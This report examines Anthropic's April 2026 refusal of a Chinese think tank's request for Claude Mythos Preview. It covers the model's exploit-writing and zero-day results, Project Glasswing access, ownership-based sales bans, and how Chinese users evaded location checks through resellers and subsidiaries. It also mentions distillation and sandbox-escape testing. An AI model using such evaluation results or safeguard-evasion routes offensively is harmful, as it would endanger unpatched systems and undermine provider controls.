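# Anthropic's refusal of Chinese access to Claude Mythos (April 2026)

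## What was Claude Mythos Preview, and who could use it in April 2026?

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic refused to let China use Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model it had judged too dangerous to release to the public. A representative of a Chinese think tank had pressed for access at an unofficial meeting in Singapore. The request was also unofficial, but US officials believed Beijing had approved it. The New York Times reported the exchange in mid-May, days before Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing. Most of the world's governments also lacked access, so how much the refusal mattered depends on what the model could do and who else had it.

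Anthropic, a San Francisco company, develops the Claude family of large language models and sells access to them. It announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, after its own staff had worked with early versions since late February. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that writes prose and code. It can also break into computers, though Anthropic did not train it specifically to do so. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a report by the company's security testers, attributes this ability to general gains in coding, reasoning and working unaided.

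### Finding flaws and using them

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what its makers never intended, such as crash a server or read another user's files. If the makers do not yet know about the flaw, it is a zero-day. An exploit is working code that takes advantage of a flaw. Once the makers learn of a flaw, they can write a patch, but every machine stays open to attack until its owner installs it. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) calls this interval the "patch gap" and notes that the patch shows attackers where to look.

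Defenders and attackers both start by reading the code, guessing where it might fail and running it to test the guess. Defenders often also have to show that the flaw does real damage, because the volunteers who maintain much of the world's software receive many worthless reports. The work differs only afterwards, when defenders write a patch and attackers break in.

A month before the announcement, Anthropic had described Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, as far better at finding and fixing security flaws than at exploiting them. Mythos Preview could do both. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic was most worried in its internal testing by the model's ability to turn a flaw into a complete attack.

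### What the tests measured

Secondary accounts often give Mythos Preview a 72.4% success rate at writing exploits, a figure from a single test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document released with the announcement. Anthropic gave the model five attempts at each of 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147, for a total of 250 attempts. The browser's makers had since fixed the flaws. An attempt counted as a full success if the model ran its own code on the test system and copied a secret from one place to another. The model did this in 181 attempts (72.4%) and gained partial control in 29 more. In an earlier version of the experiment, Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits in several hundred tries.

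The jump is real, but 72.4% is much higher than the share of flaws the model could exploit. The test left out the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the machine. Nearly every success also relied on the same two flaws, whichever crash the model started from. When Anthropic removed those two, full successes fell to 4.4%, according to *Section 3*, an online guide that gives the values in the card's charts. The 72.4% therefore measures how reliably the model spotted the two most exploitable flaws and made them work.

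Two academic tests from May answer part of this objection. For ExploitBench, Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley collected 41 old flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and left the engine's own sandbox switched on. Cheng and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine's process on 21 of them. Only one other model on the public scoreboard did so, twice, with the help of proprietary software. ExploitGym is broader, with 898 known flaws, and allows two hours for each with most defences switched off. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of them, against 15 for Opus 4.6. Anthropic ran its own models in both tests, though Lee and Brumley checked the ExploitBench results.

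Anthropic's testers turned to zero-days, or previously unknown flaws, partly because a model may remember the answers to known ones from its training data. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic could describe only the few that the software's makers had already fixed. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that allowed an attacker to crash any machine running it remotely. Another had been in FFmpeg, a video library, for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Carlini and colleagues did not rate the FFmpeg flaw critical and thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. In the Linux kernel, the model combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's rights to complete control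 of the machine.

None of this took much money or skill. The thousand runs that turned up the OpenBSD flaw and several dozen other findings cost less than $20,000. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model in the evening to find a way into a program and had a working exploit the next morning.

These are the company's own reports about its product. The best outside check from April is the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The institute, a British government body, gave the model puzzles in which it had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden marker. Mythos Preview solved the expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025, 73% of the time. The institute also built a simulated company network. Taking it over completely requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human about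 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

The simulated network had no defenders watching it, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had a foothold, but declined to say whether it could beat good defences. The model also failed a simulation of an industrial control system, which it went on to solve by late May. Other outside testers, whose results Anthropic included in the System Card, found that an early version could not devise any new way out of a properly configured, fully patched sandbox. The model was a large step beyond anything on sale at the time, but these results fall well short of the ability to open any system in the world, which some of the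 alarmed coverage suggested it had.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic chose to hold the model back largely because of these results. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it uses to assess catastrophic risks, did not require the restriction, and in the System Card it rated those risks as low overall. Anthropic's concern was ordinary misuse, because it had no safeguards that could reliably block an attacker's request while allowing a defender's very similar one. There was no public release until June, when Anthropic released a successor, Claude Fable 5, with added safeguards.

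In the meantime, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. It launched with 11 partners: Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the chip makers NVIDIA and Broadcom; the network and security firms Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Cisco; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also joined. The figure of "about 40" users in press accounts usually covers only these additional organisations; with the launch partners, the total was around 50. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for participants and gave another $4 million to open-source security groups.

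The terms limited partners to cybersecurity work. They could search their own code and open-source code for flaws, test finished programs without seeing the source, and stage mock attacks on their own systems. Anthropic ran classifiers, programs that flag suspicious exchanges, but did not let them block anything because it did not want to hinder the defenders. With few technical limits on how partners used the model, Anthropic relied mainly on having picked the right partners.

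When Anthropic itself found a flaw in open-source software, its staff or an outside security firm reproduced it, reassessed its severity and then told the maintainers privately. By convention, the details stay secret for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch appears if that comes sooner. In a progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that reviewers had examined 1,752 suspected flaws that the model had rated high or critical. About 91% were real, but only 62% deserved the rating.

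Fixing the flaws was far slower than finding them. The partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their own software by then, and Mozilla had fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox. Volunteers could not keep up, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Of the 530 serious open-source flaws Anthropic had reported, 75 had a patch. Across all severities, there were 97 patches for 1,596 reports that day, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith's (2026) post to a security mailing list. The proportion patched had roughly doubled by 2 November, when Anthropic (2026) listed 5,087 reports and knew of 629 patches.

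In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) welcomed the discoveries but found something "fishy" in the data and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to take it on trust. His objection is fair for the thousands of flaws that outsiders could not inspect. Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports, which will let outsiders confirm later that it held those reports in April, but they don't show how serious the flaws are. If the counts are even roughly right, the backlog raised the stakes of every decision about access that spring, because anyone else who obtained the model could have found many of the same flaws before they were fixed.

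### What "access" meant

Partners in Project Glasswing had hosted access to Mythos Preview, which meant they sent requests to Anthropic's service, or to the cloud services of Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and got the answers back. Anthropic could monitor that traffic, limit it and cut a customer off. Nobody in the project received a copy of the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model on their own machines, remove its safeguards and keep using it indefinitely.

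Users with hosted access can still keep whatever the model produces, including descriptions of unpatched flaws and working exploits, even after their accounts are closed. They can also collect the model's answers in bulk and train another model on them to copy its abilities, a practice known as distillation. The copy is usually weaker than the original, but its owner has the weights. The provider must also keep unauthorised users out, and within two weeks of the launch Anthropic was investigating a report that some had gained access to a version of Mythos.

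### Who had it by mid-May

Almost nobody outside the United States had access. All 11 launch partners were American. Britain was the only other country with access, through its AI Security Institute, according to *Anthropic's New AI Model Sets Off Global Alarms*, a New York Times article of 22 April that the Miami Herald reprinted. In *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, The Decoder listed the National Security Agency, America's electronic intelligence service, among the roughly 50 users.

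The European Union asked for access for weeks without getting it. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reported that the European Commission, the EU's executive, had held four or five meetings with Anthropic by 11 May, while OpenAI was already sharing its own specialised security model with EU authorities. An EU official had told the New York Times that the two sides could not agree on how to share Mythos. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, suggested to Schaefer a simpler reason, that the British institute had a record as a tester while the Commission's AI Office was "an unknown quantity". The Commission said it would ensure access, if needed, once the office gained enforcement powers in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Germany's cybersecurity agency had no access either, though its president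 had met Anthropic staff in San Francisco.

Elsewhere, banks and payment companies were the first to seek access. Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reports that Indian firms, including Razorpay and Pine Labs, were asking for it by 17 April. By the end of the month, the Indian government was negotiating with both Washington and Anthropic on behalf of its companies, according to Kumar's *India In Talks With US, Anthropic To Get Mythos' Early Access* (2026). Japan's three largest banks also sought access through the US government. They met the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, in Tokyo on 12 May, and the American side indicated that it would view their request favourably, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). The next day, a source told Reuters that the banks would have the model before the end of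 the month (*Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks*, 2026).

Those talks involved the US government because Anthropic was no longer deciding alone. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in late April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 organisations, for a total of 120. Officials were worried about security and doubted that the company had enough computing power to serve so many users. Anthropic told Axios, for *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), that computing power was "not a constraint" and that it was discussing access for more parties with the government. On 2 June it extended access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reports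 that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was about to become the first EU body with access, but learned later that month that it would not get it.

China was one of many countries without access to Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, and lacking access did not by itself mark a country as an adversary. But officials in Brussels, Delhi and Tokyo had already held meetings and had some prospect of getting access, whereas Anthropic had treated China differently from the first day. Its announcement of 7 April named China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as sources of state-sponsored cyberattacks, and called the model's abilities another reason for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead in AI technology". Asked about the model that month, Liu Pengyu, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, told the New York Times that China was not familiar with the specifics.

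## What happened at the Singapore meeting, and how well is it established?

In April 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington, hosted a closed meeting of American and Chinese experts in Singapore. A representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic officials at the meeting for access to Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic refused. The New York Times reported the exchange on or about 11 May. The exact date of the meeting is not public, but it probably took place after the model was announced on 7 April.

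The Times report is behind a paywall, and many readers know it only from other outlets' summaries. In TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, one of the more detailed summaries, the representative "cornered" the Anthropic officials and "pushed" for access. Keegan, in *China seeking access to Anthropic’s Mythos model*, wrote more mildly that a think-tank employee "approached" Anthropic's representatives at a conference. Neither account specifies whether this happened in a session or privately during a break. A request made to the whole table would look more like a prepared position.

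The two accounts agree on the city, the month, the think tank and the refusal, but they are not independent, because both depend on the Times. The Times relied on unnamed sources for the exchange between the two sides.

### How strong each claim is

The meeting itself is publicly confirmed. Matt Sheehan, who organised it for Carnegie, defended such meetings but would not discuss what anyone said at this one. Participants in unofficial talks normally keep the contents private, so his silence is not evidence of whether the request was made.

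The accounts of the request and the refusal rest on the unnamed sources, but they are still fairly easy to believe. The Times named the host and the city, so attendees could readily have contradicted a false account, and no public denial from Anthropic, Carnegie or the Chinese side has come to light. Anyone who knew Anthropic's policy on China would also have expected a refusal.

Beijing's part in the request is much less certain. According to TelecomLive, US officials told the Times that Beijing had "almost certainly" approved it. Keegan reported that Washington saw the approach as a possible attempt to get the model for the Chinese government. Whether Beijing approved the request and whether the model was meant for the government are separate questions. A think tank could have had permission to ask but wanted the model for its own researchers, or an employee could have asked without permission,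 hoping to bring something useful back to a ministry.

Neither account gives the officials' evidence. The officials may have had intelligence about this think tank, or they may have reasoned from how Chinese think tanks usually work. If they reasoned from the general pattern, "almost certainly" reflects a general view of China and provides no further information about the Singapore meeting.

The timing is another reason for caution. The National Security Council had reacted to the exchange with alarm, and the administration was arguing over how tightly to control advanced models. Keegan mentions a Washington Post report that an executive order letting intelligence agencies evaluate new models before release might be imminent. News that China was seeking access to the most restricted American model helped anyone who wanted tighter controls. The officials may still be right, but their conclusion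 would be more convincing if they had disclosed the grounds for it.

Nobody has disclosed which think tank it was, who spoke, what words they used or what they meant by "access". The meaning of "access" matters most for judging the request. The representative may have wanted Chinese specialists to test the model, as Britain's AI Security Institute had done, or Chinese organisations to search their own software for flaws, as the Indian companies in Bloomberg's report wanted to do. A request for the model's weights would have been far more drastic. Hosted access is the most likely meaning, because even the Project Glasswing partners had nothing more, but this is a guess.

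### What a Track 2 dialogue is for

Diplomats call talks between governments Track 1, and talks whose participants do not formally represent their governments Track 2. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of a typical Track 2 meeting. Former officials met experts from universities, think tanks and industry in Beijing in October 2025 for four days of off-the-record discussions. The organisers afterwards published an agreed text and the delegates' names. Company staff often attend such meetings, so Anthropic's presence in Singapore was not unusual.

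Governments find these meetings useful because a formal proposal reveals what they want and risks an embarrassing public refusal. A well-connected scholar can instead raise an idea as a personal suggestion. The participants on the other side respond, then tell their own officials about it. If the response is encouraging, diplomats can take the idea up. If not, the government has made no formal proposal. The Star's *Unofficial US-China dialogue* (2022) describes track two as a way to explore options "when official channels are blocked".

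Something like this happened after Singapore, at least on the American side, when word of an unofficial Chinese participant's request to a private company reached the White House. What the participant told anyone in Beijing, before or after, is unknown. A scholar passing on a ministry's idea may use the same words as one with an idea of their own, which is why such a channel is convenient for governments and hard for outsiders to interpret.

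Official channels between the US and China on AI were nearly blocked that April. The two governments had held only one dialogue on it, in Geneva in May 2024. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, recalls that the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Singer, who works at Carnegie and convenes Track 2 dialogues on AI, concludes that the two sides had expected different conversations.

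Unofficial contacts continued in the meantime. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, whose writer had taken part in some of them, described the same mismatch a few days before the Times report. Chinese participants talked mostly about American chip restrictions, model registration, content rules and copyright. Some asked why the United States should lead a conversation on AI safety when it had no basic federal AI law. The Americans wanted to discuss catastrophic risks and loss of control over AI systems.

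Some of the Americans also proposed working together on testing, safety standards and ways to reduce risk, and argued that neither country would need to share its core models or sensitive technical details. If that was the usual offer, the Singapore request went well beyond it, because the Chinese representative wanted to use the model itself.

Sheehan later argued, in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), for limited exchanges on how to test for dangerous abilities, with Track 2 dialogues handling the less sensitive subjects. The paper does not mention Singapore. He concedes that learning to test for an ability can come close to learning to build it. His rule of thumb is to share techniques that add far more to safety than to capability, such as one that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. Access to a model that writes exploits would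 be hard to justify under that rule, unless it came with very tight limits.

He does not think such talks require trust. He writes that American officials cannot take a Chinese assurance about safety at face value, but can often tell in conversation whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. On that view, even an unwelcome request has some use, because the Americans learn what the Chinese side wants.

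The approaching summit between Trump and Xi gave both sides a reason to try out ideas that spring. On 24 April, according to Geopolitechs, a US Treasury official told the media that AI would be on the summit's agenda. *The U.S.-China Relationship Heads Toward Stabilization* (Thornton and Sparkman, 2026) records that another American organisation held its annual Track 2 meeting with Chinese experts in May, just before the summit. The timing would have been very good for a Chinese ministry that wanted to know whether access to Mythos was negotiable. But any Chinese expert at the Singapore meeting would have had Mythos in mind for the same reason, even without a ministry's prompting.

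### Was Beijing asking?

US officials told the Times that Beijing had approved the request for Mythos. Headlines saying that "China" asked for it suggest something stronger, that the government ordered the request. Beijing may also have heard about the request only afterwards.

Chinese think tanks have close ties to the state. When Australia's Lowy Institute held an unofficial (Track 2) dialogue in Shanghai in April 2025, the delegation from the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies included participants from China's foreign ministry, according to the Lowy Institute's *Australia–China Track II Strategic Dialogue in Shanghai* (2025). An institute at Fudan University, which has reprinted Global Times' *US Treasury’s hacking accusation unfounded, China opposes disinformation out of political purposes* (2024) on its website, displays a banner there naming it a key partner for the ministry's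 policy research from 2025 to 2027.

A think tank with ties like these could easily have cleared such a request in advance or made it on a ministry's behalf, but the ties don't establish that this one did. No one has linked either of the two institutions in these examples to the Singapore request, and staff at an institution that has a research partnership with a ministry don't always speak for the ministry.

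AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects views that several Chinese experts published around the summit. It cautions that these views do not reflect official policy, though they help shape the debate in China. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought a sweeping agreement with the United States was unrealistic and preferred narrow technical exchanges, such as on how to evaluate a model's safety. Cai Cuihong of Fudan wanted exchanges to be reciprocal and warned that China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, cited Mythos as an example of how fast AI was advancing.

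None of the views in that collection includes a call for access to an American model. An open campaign by Beijing would probably have left some trace there, but a quiet test of the idea would not, so the absence of such a call is evidence only against accounts that describe an open campaign.

Some Chinese experts' concerns about foreign access to Chinese models are a better reason to doubt that the request reflected a settled government position. According to Geopolitechs, these experts feared that joint testing would let American intelligence collect information on China's leading AI companies, and they were likely to consider any deep inspection of Chinese models unacceptable. Asking to use a rival's most sensitive model invites the same request in return, so officials who shared this fear would have had reason to hesitate. The argument has limits, because using a model through its maker's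 service reveals much less than inspecting its weights.

So many others wanted the model that a Chinese specialist would not have needed instructions to ask for it. One who found the company's officials at the same meeting might well have asked on the spur of the moment.

The request may also have been closer to a complaint. In Geneva, the Chinese side had used a conversation about AI safety to object to American export controls. Someone who pressed Anthropic on why China could not have Mythos might have wanted to protest the exclusion, with little hope of getting access. The available descriptions don't have enough detail to show whether the request was a serious proposal or a protest.

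Beijing's approval is therefore plausible, and the officials who called it almost certain may have had good evidence. But no public evidence shows that anyone in the Chinese government told the representative to ask, or that Anthropic had received a government request when it refused.

### How the story changed in retelling

Many outlets left the think tank out of the headline, and some left it out entirely, so the request appeared to come from the Chinese government. Keegan writes in both the headline and the text that "China" sought access, and only in the next sentence identifies the person who asked as a think-tank employee.

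The European Conservative's *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Access to Restricted “Mythos” AI Model* says Anthropic refused "on the spot", a detail that neither TelecomLive nor Keegan reported. It also calls Mythos "digital-weapons-grade" technology, as though this were an official category, but doesn't name anyone who classified it that way.

Nihon Wire's *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Think Tank's Request for Access* (2026) departs furthest from the original. It presents itself as a translation, with commentary, of an article from the Japanese outlet Gigazine, but it omits the Singapore meeting and sets the events "behind closed doors in San Francisco". In its account, the think tank requests "evaluation access" for AI safety research, and Anthropic refuses because of export controls and its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gigazine's article gives none of these reasons. The claim about the policy is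 also doubtful, since the policy had not required Anthropic to hold the model back.

Neither TelecomLive nor Keegan gives any reason for the request. The invented reason matters because it would change what Anthropic refused. If the think tank had offered to test Mythos for dangers, it would have been asking for roughly the access the British institute already had, and critics could accuse Anthropic of rejecting a safety check because of the tester's nationality.

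Secondhand accounts also differ on whether Anthropic commented on the Times report. A remark attributed to the company that week is weak evidence unless it can be traced to a spokesperson or document.

### What the parties said later

None of the parties has publicly settled what happened. Singer's article of 13 May, published about two days after the Times report, discusses Mythos but does not mention the request. He argued that the two countries should compare testing methods, with clear limits on what each side shared. The Chinese foreign ministry does not seem to have responded publicly to the Times report.

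Chinese officials later showed interest in access. By August, *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) was describing a private fear in China of an American model it could not use. According to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue*, Bloomberg had cited unnamed people familiar with officials' thinking, who said officials saw models like Mythos as potential offensive weapons and questioned why Anthropic was denying China access for normal purposes. This makes it somewhat easier to believe that the April request was approved, since the representative had asked for what officials later thought China should have. But the officials may have reached that view only after the refusal became news, and their complaint could equally have been about Anthropic's general ban on Chinese users.

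Anthropic addressed Chinese access in June, during a separate dispute with the White House over its newer models. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), a spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in its conversations with the company. The spokesperson added that Anthropic prohibits access to its products from within China. The first statement answered a question about the June dispute, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the account of the Singapore meeting.

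## Which rules already kept China off Anthropic's models?

Long before the Singapore meeting, Anthropic's terms forbade anyone in China to use its models. The ban covered the ordinary Claude models sold to the public as well as Mythos Preview, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended it to Chinese-owned businesses in other countries. Anthropic wrote these rules itself. A separate clause of the contract requires customers to obey American export and sanctions law, but a customer can comply with that law and still break Anthropic's rules.

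### The list of supported countries

Anthropic publishes a list of the countries and regions where it offers its services and forbids their use anywhere else. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are not on the list, which makes them unsupported regions. The restriction is at least two years older than the request in Singapore. Terms dated March 2024 already required businesses using Claude through Google's cloud, and their users, to use it only in supported countries (Anthropic, 2024).

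Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the list part of the contract that business customers accept when they sign up. The list also applies to the customer's own users, so a London company that builds a chatbot on Claude cannot offer it to people in Shanghai. The same terms forbid customers to resell access without Anthropic's approval, to use the service to train competing AI models, or to help anyone else do either. An AI developer in China who used Claude to train a rival model would therefore break the contract both by being in China and by training the model.

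For a long time, Anthropic enforced its list of supported regions mainly by checking where people were and how they paid. In June 2025, Anthropic's help pages limited Claude.ai to customers "physically located" in a supported region. If a customer's card failed, Anthropic told them to check that the billing address was in a supported location. Business customers must also answer reasonable requests to verify their identity. Anthropic can suspend an account if it reasonably believes that the customer, or any of the customer's users, has broken the regional rules.

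Location checks left a gap because a Chinese company could set up a subsidiary in Singapore, have it buy access to Claude with a Singaporean card and use the model there without breaking the letter of the rules.

### The ownership rule

Anthropic closed that gap, at least on paper, on 4 September 2025. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any company or organisation "whose ownership structures subject them to control" from a place like China, regardless of where it operates. This includes entities more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions. Press summaries usually mention only the 50% threshold, which is narrower than the full rule.

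Suppose a Chinese parent owns 60% of a software company in Singapore and local investors own the rest. Anthropic bars the company, even if all its staff live in Singapore and none of them is Chinese. If the parent owned 40%, the company could stay a customer. A joint venture split exactly in half would also pass the numerical test, because the rule covers only stakes above 50%.

Because the rule covers stakes held "directly or indirectly", the parent can't avoid it by holding its 60% through another company, such as an Irish firm it owns outright. The case is less clear if the parent owns only 60% of the Irish firm, which in turn owns 60% of the Singapore company, because multiplying the stakes gives 36%. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain how to count such stakes. But the parent controls the Irish firm and the Irish firm controls the Singapore company, so the general ban on control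 from China would still apply.

For the same reason, a stake below 50% doesn't guarantee access. The parent's 40% might carry most of the votes or the right to appoint the board, which would put the company under Chinese control through its ownership structure. The 2025 wording tied control to ownership, so it is less clear whether it covered control without shares, for example through a loan or a supply contract. The 50% test also mentioned only companies as owners, so it was unclear whether it covered a rich individual in China. Later descriptions of the policy settle most of this. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), the policy applies if people or organisations in an unsupported region own a majority of a company or control it.

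Anthropic mainly targeted overseas subsidiaries, which it feared could serve Chinese military and intelligence agencies. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*, drawing on the Financial Times, mentions a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore and lists ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the groups that might lose access. The ban also covered companies that used Claude through a cloud provider. Otherwise, a subsidiary could have switched to buying the same model from Amazon or Google.

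An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would reduce revenue by "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). The executive also expected to lose some business to competitors, The Decoder reported. Neither account specifies whether the figure covers one year or longer. A loss of that size means Chinese-owned companies had been substantial customers, although Anthropic had excluded China itself for at least 18 months. The actual loss may have been smaller than estimated, because a company that found another way to reach Claude would have kept paying for it.

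### How OpenAI and Google compared

Semafor was too broad in calling the ownership rule the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China. OpenAI's products were already unavailable there, as Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) noted on the same day. Anthropic's rule was new because it turned away customers in permitted countries based on who owned them. An outside expert quoted in Daily Tribune's *AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) called it the first "formal, public prohibition of this kind" by a major American AI company. If the expert was right, neither OpenAI nor Google had published an ownership ban by then. That fits the executive's expectation that competitors would pick up some of the lost business.

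Anthropic was also stricter in practice than OpenAI. In June 2026, WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* reported that people in China could generally open and keep a ChatGPT account if they disguised their location and had a foreign phone number and payment method. Many who took the same precautions with Claude had their accounts suspended without warning, because Anthropic was looking for accounts it suspected people in China of controlling.

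OpenAI tightened its own rules that autumn. On 21 October 2026 it announced a review, starting on 20 November, of outside platforms that connect users directly to its models. The platforms must meet OpenAI's safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations, according to EconoTimes. Such a review could make it harder for resellers to operate, including those serving China, but it does not depend on who owns the customer.

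Google competes with Anthropic but also sells Claude through its cloud. Businesses that buy Claude this way must follow Anthropic's regional rules, whatever Google allows for its own Gemini models. If Google had no ownership rule of its own, a Chinese-owned company in Singapore could therefore have lost access to Claude on Google's cloud and still bought Gemini from Google.

### How people in China kept using Claude

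Anthropic's rules kept out far fewer people than their wording suggests. WIRED described a busy underground trade, with sellers offering Claude accounts on the Chinese shopping site Taobao and the messaging service Telegram. More recently, intermediaries known as "transfer stations" began buying access to Claude outside China and passing it on to users inside, mostly start-ups and professionals who wanted something more reliable than an account that might suddenly disappear.

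The transfer stations broke the bans on unapproved resale and on use in China. They were also hard to catch because Anthropic's records listed an intermediary in a supported country as the customer, not the people using the model.

Demand was strongest among programmers. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who studied the black market, told WIRED that Chinese developers overwhelmingly preferred Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to domestic coding tools. Matt Sheehan, who had organised the Singapore meeting, added that Chinese policymakers and engineers were much less troubled than Americans by using a rival country's products. The Decoder had underestimated how much Chinese developers liked Claude when Anthropic announced the ownership rule. It expected the rule to have little effect in China for the time being, since Chinese companies had good models of their own and would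 go on using them.

Anthropic responded by beginning to check users' identities as well as their locations in April 2026, the month of the Singapore meeting. It may ask a user for a government ID and a selfie. Michael Aciman, a spokesperson, told WIRED that the company used a changing set of detection systems and had worked to disrupt the networks that relayed Claude into China.

Large companies had found their own ways around the ban. On 2 July the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Ant, the Chinese payments group, had given employees corporate Claude accounts linked to its Singapore entity. They reached these accounts through the company's internal network, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had reimbursed engineers for what they spent, according to Investing.com's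 summary, *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* (2026). Other companies got access through cloud providers.

Chang (2026), in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*, reported that Anthropic was by then stepping up its efforts to detect such indirect use. The Ant accounts show why it had to. A Chinese group using a Singapore entity to get Claude is almost exactly the case Anthropic described when it announced the ownership rule, ten months before these accounts came to light. An ownership rule works only if the seller knows who owns each customer and who is using the model, and a subsidiary's registration papers alone don't show either.

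All of this concerned models that Anthropic sold openly. Resellers need an account they can share, and Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to organisations it had picked, so the trade in ordinary Claude accounts offered Chinese users no easy route to it. That may help explain the think tank's request, since Chinese users had been getting every other Claude model for years.

### The limits on Fable 5

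On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Mythos Preview's successor, Claude Fable 5, to the public, so it could no longer protect the model by hand-picking customers. People in China began posting their impressions almost immediately. Anthropic had expected that some users would get past its account checks or misuse the model from permitted countries, and had built further limits into the service.

Classifiers screened each request for work on cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, distillation and the development of advanced AI models. Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answered any request they flagged. *Claude Fable 5 curbs* (Constantin, 2026) describes the limits as an attempt to keep China's AI laboratories away from Anthropic's most powerful public model. Because the classifiers respond to the content of a request rather than its sender, they can work even when a Chinese developer has a convincing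 foreign account, but they also affect a researcher in Boston who asks for help with the same task.

Western researchers objected loudly, mainly because Anthropic had hidden one of the limits from users. Anthropic had written in Fable 5's 319-page system card that its interventions on "frontier LLM development" would "not be visible to the user". Researchers who got a poor answer could not tell whether Fable 5 had failed or Opus 4.8 had replaced it, so any experiment that relied on the model would be hard to interpret.

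Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the non-profit research group fast.ai, objected to the limit itself. He argued that if the aim was to slow down AI that improves itself, the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier AI work and let everyone else use it, so that the leader would stop pulling ahead. Anthropic had done roughly the opposite by restricting its customers' work on advanced models while keeping its own access. However, Howard's proposal would not have addressed Anthropic's worry about China, because "everyone else" would include Chinese laboratories.

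Anthropic ended the secrecy within about two days but kept the limit. It announced that users would see when a request went to Opus 4.8, and that developers whose software sent a flagged request would get a reason for the refusal. In *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying, "We made the wrong tradeoff." The spokesperson also maintained that the safeguards did not affect the vast majority of coding and machine-learning work.

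The company gave a commercial reason and a national security reason for keeping the limit. Its terms forbid customers to build competing AI systems, a restriction that it called standard across the industry. It also did not want Claude to help foreign adversaries catch up with the United States and its allies in advanced chips and the software that runs them, for example by optimising the adversaries' own chips. Constantin's account of the limits as aimed at China fits the national security reason, but the commercial reason applies just as much to American rivals, which helps to explain why Western researchers reacted so badly to the limits.

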